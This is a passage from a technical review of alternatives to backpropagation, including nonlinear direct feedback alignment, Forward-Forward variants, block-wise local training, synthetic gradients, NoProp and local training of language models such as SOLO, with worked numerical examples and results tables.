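An epoch on CIFAR-100 has about 195 batches, so the exact steps made up roughly 0.5% of the updates, but they raised direct feedback alignment's accuracy by 38 points on ResNet-56. Caillon and colleagues suggest that the exact steps counteract noise in the Jacobian estimates, but direct feedback alignment doesn't use those estimates, so the explanation is at best incomplete. The transformer received one feedback signal per block, and backpropagation still ran inside its attention layers.

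Roy, Apolinario and colleagues (2025) addressed the same weakness in *Feedback Alignment Meets Low-Rank Manifolds* by giving the feedback more structure. They split each weight matrix into its singular value decomposition, a product of simpler matrices, and trained the layer in that form.

### A small network in place of the matrix

In October 2026, Lin, Fan and colleagues argued in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that no single matrix, fixed or learned, can send the right error signal back to a layer. Backpropagation carries the output error to a layer through the Jacobian of everything above it, which differs from one input to the next. If a unit higher up is off for one image and on for the next, error should pass back through it only for the second image. A single matrix combines the output errors in the same way for both images, and the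 mismatch gets worse as more layers separate the hidden units from the output.

Their replacement is a small surrogate network for each hidden layer, with two layers of weights and 128 hidden units. The surrogate learns to predict the correct label from the layer's activities, and the gradient of its own loss does not reach the main network. To train the main network, they pass the real error from the final output back through the surrogate.

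The surrogate resembles the auxiliary head from the first section, whose weight of 0.6 and own error of −0.4 gave w1 a gradient of −0.48. If the same head only carries back the real output error of −0.2, the gradient is −0.2 × 0.6 × 2 = −0.24, compared with −0.32 for backpropagation. The direction still depends on the surrogate, but training no longer pushes the hidden layer to solve the task by itself.

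| Network and dataset | Separate modules | Direct feedback alignment | With surrogates | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, ImageNet | 3 | 44.20% | 61.28% | 69.22% |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 3 | 0.72% | 66.27% | 73.58% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 4 (every layer) | 71.59% | 78.62% | 81.36% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 72.73% | 85.36% | 92.23% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 60.62% | 81.53% | 92.23% |
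| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 28.76% | 91.15% | 92.26% |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 24.31% | 77.88% | 92.26% |

The ImageNet result for ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, is the most striking, because direct feedback alignment hardly learned anything there. But the ImageNet runs cut each network into only three modules and used ordinary gradients inside each, so only the lower two modules depended on the substitute feedback. Accuracy drops when networks are cut into more modules. On CIFAR-100, a 16-module ResNet-32 reached 50.45%, against 67.98% for backpropagation. Lin and colleagues call this version layer-wise, but each module above the first is a residual block with its own internal gradients. Only the small four-layer convolutional network strictly tests layer-by-layer training.

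The experiments support part of the argument about nonlinearity. Most of the improvement over direct feedback alignment came from having a surrogate that learns, and a smaller part from making it nonlinear. In the four-module ResNet-32, a surrogate that learns but has no activation function, with the same number of weights, scored 81.03% on CIFAR-10, 8.3 points above direct feedback alignment. Adding the activation function raised accuracy by another 4.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the two gains were 19.5 and 8.7 points.

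A better surrogate also takes longer to run. A four-layer surrogate raised ResNet-32's accuracy from 85.36% to 87.82%, but the backward computation then took 4.87 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.45 for backpropagation. The two-layer surrogate took 0.78 milliseconds, assuming that all the modules compute their updates in parallel. In AlexNet, an older eight-layer convolutional network, surrogates almost as deep as the layers they replaced came close to backpropagation's accuracy but were only 1.1 times as fast as backpropagation.

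## The Forward-Forward algorithm

Feedback alignment and target propagation change how the output error reaches each layer, but no layer can update until it arrives. The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, avoids this delay by replacing the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as an image of a 7 with the label 7, and the other uses wrong data, such as the same image with the label 3. Each layer learns to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the wrong data.

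### One layer, two passes

A layer's score for an input is its goodness, the sum of its squared activities:

G = y₁² + y₂² + …

A threshold θ turns goodness into a probability that the data are real, σ(G − θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability is one half when the goodness equals the threshold. If G⁺ is the goodness on real data and G⁻ the goodness on wrong data, the layer's loss is

L = −log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

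The loss is small when G⁺ is well above the threshold and G⁻ is well below it.

Suppose a layer has two units, a threshold of 2 and three inputs: an image pixel with value 1, an input that is 1 when the label is 7, and an input that is 1 when the label is 3. Unit 1 has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 on these inputs, and unit 2 has weights of 0.5, 0 and 0. The image shows a 7.

- With the right label, the activities are (1.5, 0.5). The goodness is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and the probability that the data are real is σ(0.5) = 0.62.
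- With the wrong label, the activities are (1.0, 0.5). The goodness is 1.25, and the probability that the data are wrong is σ(0.75) = 0.68.

Goodness changes with a unit's activity at a rate of 2y, and the activity changes with a weight at a rate equal to its input x. The chain rule then gives, for a learning rate η:

Δw = 2η · (1 − 0.62) · y · x on real data

Δw = −2η · (1 − 0.68) · y · x on wrong data

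With η = 0.1, the update on the real data adds 0.113 to each of unit 1's weights from the pixel and label 7. The update on the wrong data subtracts 0.064 from each of its weights from the pixel and label 3. Unit 1's weights from the pixel, label 7 and label 3 become 1.049, 0.613 and −0.064. Unit 2's weights change in the same directions by smaller amounts, to 0.506, 0.038 and −0.032. Goodness rises from 2.5 to 3.06 on the real data and falls from 1.25 to 1.19 on the wrong data. The pixel is the same in both passes, so the changes to its weights mostly cancel, while the label 7 weights rise and the label 3 weights fall.

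Without the bracketed factor, the update on real data would be Hebb's rule and the update on wrong data would be its reverse. This pairing resembles contrastive Hebbian learning, but the network doesn't need to settle or have downward connections. The bracketed factor prevents the runaway weight growth of the plain Hebbian rule. If the goodness on real data reached 6, the factor would be about 0.02 and the weights would almost stop changing.

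Each layer still does gradient descent, but the chain rule runs only from the layer's loss through its goodness and activities to its weights. A connection needs only the activities at its two ends and the bracketed term, which is the same for every unit in the layer. In *The Hebbian Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Krutsylo replaced the gradient with a Hebbian update and a gate that depends on goodness. This matched ordinary Forward-Forward on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST while using less time and memory, though both fell short of backpropagation. The similar results are unsurprising, because for squared goodness the gradient is already a Hebbian product times a gate.

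Hardware researchers like the algorithm because each layer can be trained without the derivatives of any other layer. A device whose exact behaviour is unknown can therefore sit between two trained layers without blocking any learning signal. *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists implementations on microcontrollers and in physical systems whose neurons are acoustic, optical or microwave devices.

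### Hiding the goodness from the next layer

If the second layer received (1.5, 0.5) for real data and (1.0, 0.5) for wrong data, it could copy them and match the first layer's goodness without learning anything. Hinton therefore divided each layer's activities by their length before passing them on. The two lists become (0.95, 0.32) and (0.89, 0.45), which both have length 1, so the second layer can only tell them apart by their direction.

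*DeeperForward* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier convolutional variant from four layers to 14. The variant used batch normalisation, which lets each layer's goodness pass to the next. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.1% with four layers and 75.3% with 14. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because deeper layers could reuse the goodness from earlier ones.

Removing the goodness also has a drawback, because the loss directly shapes the length of the activity vector but the next layer receives only its direction. *HCL-FF* (2026) calls this the decoupling dilemma and adds another loss that pulls together the normalised features of images from the same class.

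### Making wrong data and reading out an answer

For classification, Hinton wrote the label into the image by replacing the first ten pixels of an MNIST digit with a code for one of the ten classes. This works poorly in convolutional networks, where each unit receives input from only a small patch, so a few altered corner pixels barely affect most of the layer. For training without labels, he used a mask to combine parts of two digits into a hybrid that has realistic strokes but isn't a digit. Chen and colleagues note that this method is hard to apply to photographs.

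To classify an image, the trained network processes it once with each possible label and picks the label that gives the highest total goodness across its layers. That takes ten passes for MNIST and would take 1,000 for ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on the hidden activities needs only one pass, but *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* (2025) notes that this method is less accurate.

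Later variants score all classes in one pass and can base the prediction on different layers. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* compares three options for an eight-layer network on CIFAR-100. A classifier that takes input from several layers reached 65.3% accuracy, but it needs about 257,000 weights and has to store activities from those layers. Using only the last layer gave 63.3%. Using the scores of the best layer gave 63.6% without an extra classifier, and the computation can stop at that layer.

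Hinton's results were modest. Sun and colleagues list them as 98.69% accuracy on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST score is about what an ordinary fully connected network gets when trained end to end. The CIFAR-10 score is low compared with those of convolutional networks, which share weights across the image. Hinton's network did not share weights, and Nøkland's fully connected network reached only 55% with backpropagation. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) reports that training is sensitive to the learning rate and the threshold.

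### Better wrong data

Chen and colleagues make wrong data from any set of unlabelled images by pairing each image with a different one. For real data, they pair the image with itself. The first layer applies the same weights to both images in a pair, so its input reduces to their sum, either x + x or x + x′. It learns to respond strongly to a doubled image and weakly to a mixture of two different images. Their analysis suggests that the mixtures fall between clusters of similar images, so training pushes the clusters apart. Each layer has separate thresholds for the two kinds of data. Labels are used only to train a linear classifier at the end.

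This self-contrastive version reached 98.70% on MNIST, 80.75% on CIFAR-10, 77.30% on STL-10 (a set of mostly unlabelled photographs) and 35.67% on Tiny ImageNet. *Self-Contrastive Single-Forward Learning for Efficient Forward-Forward Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as the most accurate unsupervised local method. But its CIFAR-10 score is only slightly above SoftHebb's. Deng and colleagues' structural projection method, helped by a short stretch of backpropagation in each layer, scored higher on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

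Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Forward Learning*, kept the labels and made the comparison harder. Split a layer's input into the image and the label. The goodness is then the squared distance between a projection of the image and a projection of the label, apart from a minus sign. They borrowed a loss from research on learning distances:

L = max(m + G⁻ − G⁺, 0) + λG⁻

Training stops pushing the two goodness scores apart once the right label's score exceeds the wrong label's by a margin m, while the λ term keeps the wrong label's goodness small. G⁻ is the highest goodness among several wrong labels. Raising the number of wrong labels from one to nine improved accuracy from 87.0% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.4% to 59.0% on CIFAR-100, where a single wrong label gives little information about the other 98.

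Those scores also depend on passing gradients between neighbouring layers in overlapping pairs. When the researchers replaced the backward step within each pair with fixed random feedback, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 84.75%, while backpropagation reached 90.1%.

The journal version, *Advancing the forward-forward algorithm towards high-performance deep local learning* (2026), extends the method to spiking networks, covers eight datasets and reports using less than 40% of the memory backpropagation uses. The 2024 preprint gives that figure for an 11-layer network and about 60% for a 25-layer one. This is surprising because backpropagation stores more activities with every added layer, so the relative saving should grow. In the preprint, the method also lost less accuracy than backpropagation under simulated hardware noise.

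### Deeper networks

Squared goodness makes a unit's update proportional to its own activity, so a few very active units do most of the learning. Sun and colleagues replaced the sum of squares with the mean activity, which layer normalisation removes exactly because it subtracts the mean before rescaling. They say using the mean also lets silent units learn, but their printed formula leaves out the slope of the activation function, which is zero for a silent unit. The mean does give weakly active units updates as large as those of strongly active ones.

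The change raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a 17-layer residual network from 79.4% to 86.2%. Networks with 33 and 100 layers did no better. An 18-layer network trained with backpropagation and data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images) reached 94.0%. Without augmentation, the two methods were close, but augmentation helped backpropagation much more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to weaker feature learning when every layer trains only to classify.

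Their network trained faster and used less memory with local updates than with backpropagation. A layer can update its weights as soon as it has computed its activities, then start on the next batch while the layer above processes the previous one. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 36 seconds on one GPU, compared with 52 seconds for backpropagation. On four GPUs, it took 15 seconds, compared with 20. Training used as little as 619 megabytes of memory, compared with 1,314 for backpropagation.

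### From goodness to ordinary classification

DeeperForward divides each layer's channels (sets of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions) into one group per class and uses each group's goodness as that class's score. It trains the layer on these scores with cross-entropy, so it needs no negative data or threshold. This is a local classification loss with an unusual way of computing the scores, and most of the accurate recent variants have also moved toward local classification losses.

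Giving each class its own channels becomes impractical with 1,000 classes. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* instead measures goodness in patches of each channel and uses a fixed random matrix to turn the results into class scores. It reported the first Forward-Forward result on the full ImageNet, 26.2% top-1 accuracy with an 11-layer network. An eight-layer network reached 23.0%, about half the 46.2% the same network reached with backpropagation. SoftHebb had already scored slightly higher than the Forward-Forward networks without using labels in its hidden layers, so supplying the label to every layer showed no advantage at that scale.

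Krutsylo (2025), in *Scalable Forward-Forward Algorithm*, computes the class scores with a small trainable auxiliary layer. His loss equals cross-entropy on those scores. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained strictly layer by layer reached 70.3% accuracy, against 79.1% for backpropagation. When gradients could flow within blocks, a similar network reached 81.4%, against 78.5% for backpropagation.

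Krutsylo concludes that the block version tends to outperform backpropagation, but it averages the predictions of all its blocks, while the baseline has a single classifier. The block version also took 1.2 to 4.2 times as long to train. Memory use fell by half in one network and rose by 25% in another, where the auxiliary layers scored 100 classes.

| Method | Training signal in each layer or block | Wrong data? | CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation, same study |
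|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's original | Goodness against a threshold | Yes | 59.0% | – |
| Self-contrastive | Goodness against two thresholds | Yes | 80.75% | – |
| Distance-Forward, random feedback | Margin between right and wrong labels | Yes | 84.75% | 90.1% |
| Distance-Forward, overlapping pairs | Margin between right and wrong labels | Yes | 88.15% | 90.1% |
| DeeperForward | Cross-entropy | No | 86.22% | 94.03% |
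| Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding | Cross-entropy | No | 90.50% | 91.68% |
| Scalable Forward-Forward, blocks | Cross-entropy | No | 81.38% | 78.49% |

The networks differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10 using the same residual networks, with 18, 24 and 56 layers, and a classifier whose gradient did not reach the network. Backpropagation reached 95 to 96% accuracy. Methods based on goodness, including Hinton's and the self-contrastive version, reached only 31 to 42%. Methods with a supervised local loss, a group in which they include Scalable Forward-Forward and Distance-Forward, trailed backpropagation by 5 to 8 points. The self-contrastive version's 80.75% evidently depended on a network designed for it. Wu, Liu and Chen attribute the gap to the layers' learning signals losing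 variety with depth, which a later section discusses.

These methods still use goodness to summarise a layer. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, argue that this summary is too crude. Suppose two channels are each active at one of two positions. If they are active at different positions, their activities are (1, 0) at one position and (0, 1) at the other. If they are active together, their activities are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each channel's sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so goodness can't distinguish them. Adding the channels before squaring gives 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Jiang and colleagues give each layer trainable mixtures of this kind, measured over image regions of different sizes, and train the layer with cross-entropy.

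A 16-layer network trained this way reached 50.3% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and 73.0% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Letting gradients flow within blocks of four layers raised accuracy to 54.5% on Tiny ImageNet, level with backpropagation, and to 84.0% on ImageNet-100, 3.6 points behind it. Peak memory use was still about half that of backpropagation.

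## Training each block of a network on its own loss

Like the most accurate Forward-Forward variants, block-wise training gives each part of a network its own classification loss, but it uses ordinary backpropagation within blocks of several layers. No other form of local learning has come as close to the accuracy of end-to-end training on ImageNet or been used to train language models as large.

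### Cutting the network

Training with K blocks works as follows:

1. Divide the layers into K groups of consecutive layers.
2. On the forward pass, hand each block's activities to the next block, but stop the gradient at the boundary. The next block treats what it receives as fixed data, like the pixels of an image.
3. Attach an auxiliary head to every block except the last. The head predicts the same target as the whole network, such as the class of the image or the next token, and has its own loss. The last block keeps the network's real output and loss.
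4. Backpropagate each loss through its head and its block, and no further. Update both.
5. Discard the heads after training.

Cutting the two-weight network (input 2, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 0.8, target 1) between the hidden unit and the output makes two blocks. The lower block contains w1 and the auxiliary head from the first section, which predicts 0.6 and gives w1 a gradient of −0.48. The head's weight gets a gradient of −0.4, and w2, in the upper block, gets the usual −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 becomes 0.548, the head's weight becomes 0.64 and w2 becomes 0.82. The network's output rises from 0.8 to about 0.899, compared with 0.872 after one step of backpropagation. The local step for w1 is larger only because the head's prediction started further from the target than the network's output. The lower block will stop changing once its head predicts 1, even if the network's output is still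 off target.

Backpropagation still runs inside each block, so how local the training is depends on the number of blocks. A 24-layer network trained as one block gets ordinary end-to-end training. With two equal blocks, each gradient passes through at most 12 layers and a head, and with 24 blocks it passes through one layer and a head. Deeper heads also make training less local, because a three-layer head adds almost as much to the gradient's path as a small block does.

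Cutting the gradient between blocks removes update locking between them. Once a block has run forward and backward, it can update its weights and free the memory that held its activations while the blocks above are still running. Forward locking remains because each block needs the output of the one below.

### Greedy training on ImageNet

Training is called greedy when each layer or block is trained to minimize its own loss, regardless of whether its output is useful to later layers. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) used the most extreme form, training a convolutional network one layer at a time and freezing each layer before adding the next. They showed that, under mild conditions, adding a layer need not increase the training loss, because the new layer could copy its input and the old output head could make the same predictions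 as before.

The head strongly affected what the layers learned. The simplest head averaged the layer's activities over four regions of the image and applied a linear classifier. Deeper heads added one or two convolutional layers before that classifier.

| Network on ImageNet | Training | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 8-layer design | Greedy, linear heads | 58.1% | 79.7% |
| Plain 8-layer design | Greedy, one extra layer per head | 65.7% | 86.3% |
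| Plain 8-layer design | Greedy, two extra layers per head | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| VGG-11 | Greedy, two extra layers per head | 67.6% | 88.0% |
| VGG-11 | End to end | 67.9% | 88.0% |

Linear heads were enough to beat AlexNet (56.5% top-1), the network that made deep learning prominent in 2012. The VGG-11 rows are the fairest comparison because the final networks have the same architecture and training schedule. Their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. In earlier tests on ImageNet, feedback alignment had reached 6.6% and difference target propagation 1.6%.

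Belilovsky and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the output of each layer, using CIFAR-10. In networks trained with linear heads, accuracy rose quickly over the first layers and then levelled off, while in networks trained with deeper heads it rose more slowly but ended higher. This suggests that deeper heads help because they let a layer prepare features for later layers to use, instead of requiring it to make the classes linearly separable immediately.

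Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, trained all the layers at the same time, each with two losses. The first was the usual classification loss. The second compared every pair of images in a batch and trained the layer to give similar activities to images of the same class and dissimilar activities to images of different classes. This second loss resembles the one Deng and colleagues later used, except that it uses labels to define which images count as similar.

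On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network trained with local losses had a test error of 8.40% with the classification loss alone, 7.16% with the similarity loss alone and 5.58% with both, compared with 5.99% for backpropagation. Nøkland and Eidnes chose the architectures and settings to suit the combined loss, reused those settings for backpropagation and ran each experiment once. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the combined loss and backpropagation performed similarly than that local training was better.

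Later researchers mostly worked on what the heads should contain and what they should predict. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these designs. InfoPro (2021) adds a loss for reconstructing the input, so that a block keeps information that later blocks may need. SEDONA (2021) searches for the best places to cut the network into blocks, and its developers found that the choice of cuts mattered more than the choice of heads. AugLocal (2024) builds each layer's head from a sample of the layers above it, which makes the head a small imitation of the rest of the network.

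Greedy InfoMax (Löwe et al., 2019) trains each block without labels. The block learns to pick out its own later activity, such as its response to the next part of a recording, from a set of distractors. LoCo, a related method from 2020, overlaps neighbouring blocks so that some gradient crosses each boundary.

By 2026, block-wise training had nearly caught up with backpropagation on a standard ImageNet network. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 with conventional heads as a comparison for their own method. Top-1 accuracy was 76.49% end to end, 76.27% with two blocks and 75.15% with four, while peak memory fell from 25.3 gigabytes to 18.3 and 14.0. ResNet-101, which is twice as deep, lost only 0.26 points with four blocks and used 61% less memory.

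### Predicting the gradient instead

Jaderberg and colleagues proposed a different way to keep layers from waiting for their gradients. Each layer has a small model that predicts the gradient that will arrive from the layers above, and the layer immediately updates its weights with this synthetic gradient. When a better estimate arrives, the small model trains to match it.

In the two-weight network, the model at the hidden unit would receive h = 1 and might predict an error signal of −0.1. The program would then raise w1 by 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02 without waiting for the output, and later adjust the model toward the true signal, −0.16. In a deep network the true signal usually isn't available, so each model learns from the prediction of the one above it.

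Howell (2026), in *Model of Models*, tried this on small transformers and reported a negative result. Two-layer networks classified simple shapes with 96 to 99.6% accuracy without any end-to-end backward pass, but beyond a few layers the errors compounded and accuracy collapsed. Giving each stage an auxiliary loss fixed the problem but made the predictors unnecessary. With the local losses alone, accuracy was 100% with four layers and 99.8% with six, level with end-to-end training. The local losses did less well on a generation task, with an error of 0.0033 against 0.0022 for end-to-end training.

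Howell also measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and true gradients, which was about 0.99 at the start of training and fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 once the loss had converged. Early in training, most examples require similar changes to a layer. Later, the remaining errors differ from one example to the next, and a small model can't predict them. The tasks were easy and the networks small, but these results give no reason to expect synthetic gradients to do better on harder tasks.

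The local losses also saved memory. At 24 layers they needed 740 megabytes, compared with 6,927 for backpropagation, and their memory use barely grew with depth.

### Denoising the label

Block-wise training still needs a forward pass through the whole network, because each block learns from the output of the block below it. *NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) removes that pass from training by borrowing from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In NoProp, the network removes noise from a label instead of an image.

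Each class has a list of numbers that stands for it, called its embedding. In the simplest version this list has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. To train one block, the program mixes the correct embedding u with random noise ε:

z = √a · u + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a is close to 0 for the first block, which gets almost pure noise, and close to 1 for the last. With a = 0.36, the entry for the correct class is 0.6 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the class is hard to identify. Each block receives z together with the image and learns to output the clean u. The program can make z for block 7 without running blocks 1 to 6, so all the blocks can train independently.

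To classify a new image, the network starts with pure noise in place of a label. Each block predicts the label from the image and the noisy label it receives, then passes on a weighted mix of its prediction and that noisy label, plus a little fresh noise. After ten blocks, a linear layer turns the result into a predicted class.

| Dataset | NoProp | Backpropagation, same design | Memory, NoProp | Memory, backpropagation |
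|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.47% | 99.46% | 0.49 GB | 0.87 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.25% | 79.92% | 0.64 GB | 1.17 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.93% | 45.85% | 1.23 GB | 1.73 GB |

The local method nearly matches backpropagation, but the architecture makes the task easier for it. Every block receives the whole image directly, so none depends on earlier blocks to preserve information about it. Each block also has its own convolutional and fully connected layers, which makes it a small classifier trained by backpropagation inside the block. The backpropagation baseline uses the same unusual design without data augmentation, and 80% accuracy is far below the 95% that a good residual network reaches on CIFAR-10.

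Li and colleagues argue that NoProp does not learn intermediate representations, because the designer fixes in advance what passes between blocks. They ask whether deep learning needs learned hierarchies of features. Their results show that a network can do without them on small images, but its accuracy leaves open whether this holds more generally.

### Width as a substitute for coordination

If a greedily trained layer throws away information that later layers need, a wider layer might keep more of it. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026) tested this by training four-layer and eight-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, at widths from a quarter of the standard number of channels to 32 times that number.

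They trained without labels, using the Barlow Twins loss. They made two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The loss rewards features that agree across the two copies and penalises different features that carry the same information. To measure the result, they classified each test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar features. In greedy training, they trained each of four layers for 250 passes through the data. In end-to-end training, they trained the whole network for 1,000 passes.

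Widening the four-layer network to 32 times its standard width raised accuracy by 14.76 points with greedy training and 7.97 points with end-to-end training. Greedy training was less accurate than end-to-end training at ordinary widths, nearly equal at 16 times the standard width, and more accurate at 32 times in all three runs.

Part of the reversal came from the end-to-end network getting worse late in training. In one run at the largest width, its accuracy peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes and had fallen to 75.39% by the end, while the greedy network reached 78.29% and stayed near it. Mansur and Zylberberg checked whether a learning rate that shrinks during training would prevent the decline:

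| Width | End to end | End to end, shrinking learning rate | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 67.7% | 66.6% | 63.6% |
| 8× | 77.3% | 77.9% | 75.4% |
| 16× | 77.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| 32× | 75.4% | 77.1% | 78.3% |

The shrinking rate removed more than half of the greedy network's lead at the largest width. With eight layers, the end-to-end network still reached a higher peak accuracy at the largest width tested, 16 times the standard. End-to-end training also kept a small lead in four-layer networks trained with SimCLR, a different unsupervised loss.

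The training loss makes the reversal less surprising. At 32 times the standard width, the end-to-end network had a lower Barlow Twins loss than the greedy network but worse accuracy, so past some point, lowering the loss stopped helping with classification. The experiment supports the claim that width narrows the gap, but the greedy network's win may depend on a loss that only loosely tracks accuracy. Mansur and Zylberberg did not try a supervised loss, which would test this more directly.

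### Language models

A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so a local head is harder to train and takes more compute than one that sorts images into ten classes. In an early attempt at local training in 2020, Michael Laskin and colleagues used a four-layer transformer with 6 million parameters. Its best loss was 3.62 with backpropagation, 3.73 when it was split into two separately trained blocks, and 3.76 when each layer was its own block.

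Moon and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 12-layer model of 125 million parameters and a 24-layer model of 400 million. They trained these on about 2.7 billion and 7.5 billion tokens respectively, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for the best use of computing power. They measured the loss in nats per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss 0.1 nats higher means a perplexity about 10% higher.

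The researchers compared three kinds of head. The smallest was a feedforward network followed by a readout, the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A larger one added a transformer layer. In the third design, the first block's head was also trained to predict the token after next.

| Extra loss over end-to-end training (nats) | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
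|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward heads | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Transformer heads | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Transformer heads, first one predicts two tokens | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

The gap more than doubled from two blocks to four with every design. At four blocks the gap was smaller in the larger model, but at two blocks it showed no consistent trend. Each figure comes from a single run, and differences of about 0.0025 are noise.

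Later blocks also contributed little. In the 125-million-parameter model with four blocks, the first block's head had almost the same loss throughout training as the heads above it and the final output. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia. Each block learns to predict the next token as well as it can and does little to prepare features for the next block. A larger head lowered all the losses but left them close together. This pattern is consistent with blocks discarding useful information, but as the researchers point out, it doesn't show directly that they do.

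Predicting the token after next was meant to counter this by making a block keep information that stays useful for longer. It helped at the first boundary, but requiring it of every head gave worse results than using plain transformer heads. Moon and colleagues suggest that the first block has many layers above it that can use the extra information, whereas a block near the output loses accuracy on the next token and gains little.

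They also tried a contrastive loss in the style of Greedy InfoMax, but it failed. When the distractors came from the same text, the block could find the right answer from its position alone. The block's loss became very small, while the loss at the model's output stalled at about 7.25, compared with 2.9 in ordinary local training. When the distractors came from the same position in other texts, the block learned to identify the document. Even combined with ordinary next-token prediction, this version left a gap of 0.154 nats with one cut, which is larger than the gap feedforward heads left with three cuts.

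### One readout for every block

In the usual design, each block's head has its own readout. Yin and colleagues identified this as a weakness, because such a readout gives the block no information about what the final layers do. Their method, SOLO (Shared-Output Local learning), gives every head a read-only copy of the network's final readout from the previous training step. Each head still computes its own prediction and loss, and its gradient flows back through the copy into the block. Only the final loss updates the readout itself. No gradient passes between blocks, but changes in the last block affect all the others through the shared readout.

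To explain why this should help, the researchers split the difference between a block's local gradient and its backpropagation gradient into three parts. Let W be the final readout, δ the error in the final prediction, and M the Jacobian from the block's output to the last hidden state. Let W′, δ′ and J be the same quantities for the block's head. At the block's output, the backpropagation gradient is MᵀWᵀδ and the local one is JᵀW′ᵀδ′. Their difference is

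Jᵀ(W′ − W)ᵀδ′ + JᵀWᵀ(δ′ − δ) + (J − M)ᵀWᵀδ

The terms come from differences in the readout, the error and the path the gradient takes. Backpropagation can supply the correct error and path only after running the rest of the network on the current example. The readout is a stored matrix, so it is available to a block immediately.

Suppose the upper block of the small network has a layer that multiplies by 0.8 and a readout that multiplies by 1. The output is still 0.8, and the backpropagation gradient at the hidden unit is 0.8 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.16. The lower block's head has a layer that multiplies by 0.7 and a private readout of 0.8, so it predicts 0.56 and its gradient is 0.7 × 0.8 × (−0.44) = −0.246. This differs from the backpropagation gradient by −0.086, the sum of the three terms for the differences in readout (0.062), error (−0.168) and layer (0.020). If the head shares the readout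 of 1, it predicts 0.7 and its gradient is −0.21. The readout term is then zero, the error term is −0.07 and the layer term is still 0.020, so the difference shrinks to −0.05. Sharing the readout does not guarantee a closer match, because the readout term can partly cancel the error term, as it did with the private readout. It helps here because it also improves the head's prediction.

Measurements on a 40-million-parameter model agreed with the analysis. The average cosine similarity between local and backpropagation gradients was 0.32 with a fixed random readout for each head, 0.52 with private trained readouts and 0.70 with the shared readout. In practice the readout term is small but not zero, because SOLO also keeps a learned scale for each head and its copy of the readout is one step old.

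The researchers then trained 24-layer models on 15 billion tokens and tested them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each head had two transformer layers.

| WikiText perplexity | 340M parameters | 1.3B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 28.04 | 21.61 | 20.93 |
| Two blocks, private readouts | 29.47 | 22.73 | – |
| Two blocks, SOLO | 29.05 | 22.29 | 21.57 |
| Four blocks, SOLO | 31.19 | 23.59 | 22.21 |

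At 2 billion parameters, SOLO's perplexity was 3.1% higher than backpropagation's with two blocks and 6.1% higher with four. Its average accuracy on six language tasks was 45.8% with two blocks and 45.3% with four, compared with 46.1% for backpropagation. Yin and colleagues know of no larger language models trained from scratch with local learning.

Sharing the readout accounts for only part of that success. With two blocks, it closed 29% of the perplexity gap between private readouts and backpropagation at 340 million parameters, and 39% at 1.3 billion. Private readouts were already within about 5% of backpropagation, which suggests that much of the success came from keeping 12 layers in each block.

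The gap in perplexity narrowed as the models grew, from 11.2% to 6.1% with four blocks. But every model trained on the same 15 billion tokens, about 44 per parameter for the smallest and 7.5 for the largest, so some of the narrowing could reflect shorter training relative to size. The gaps at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters formed within the first 2 billion tokens and barely changed afterwards, which counts against that explanation.

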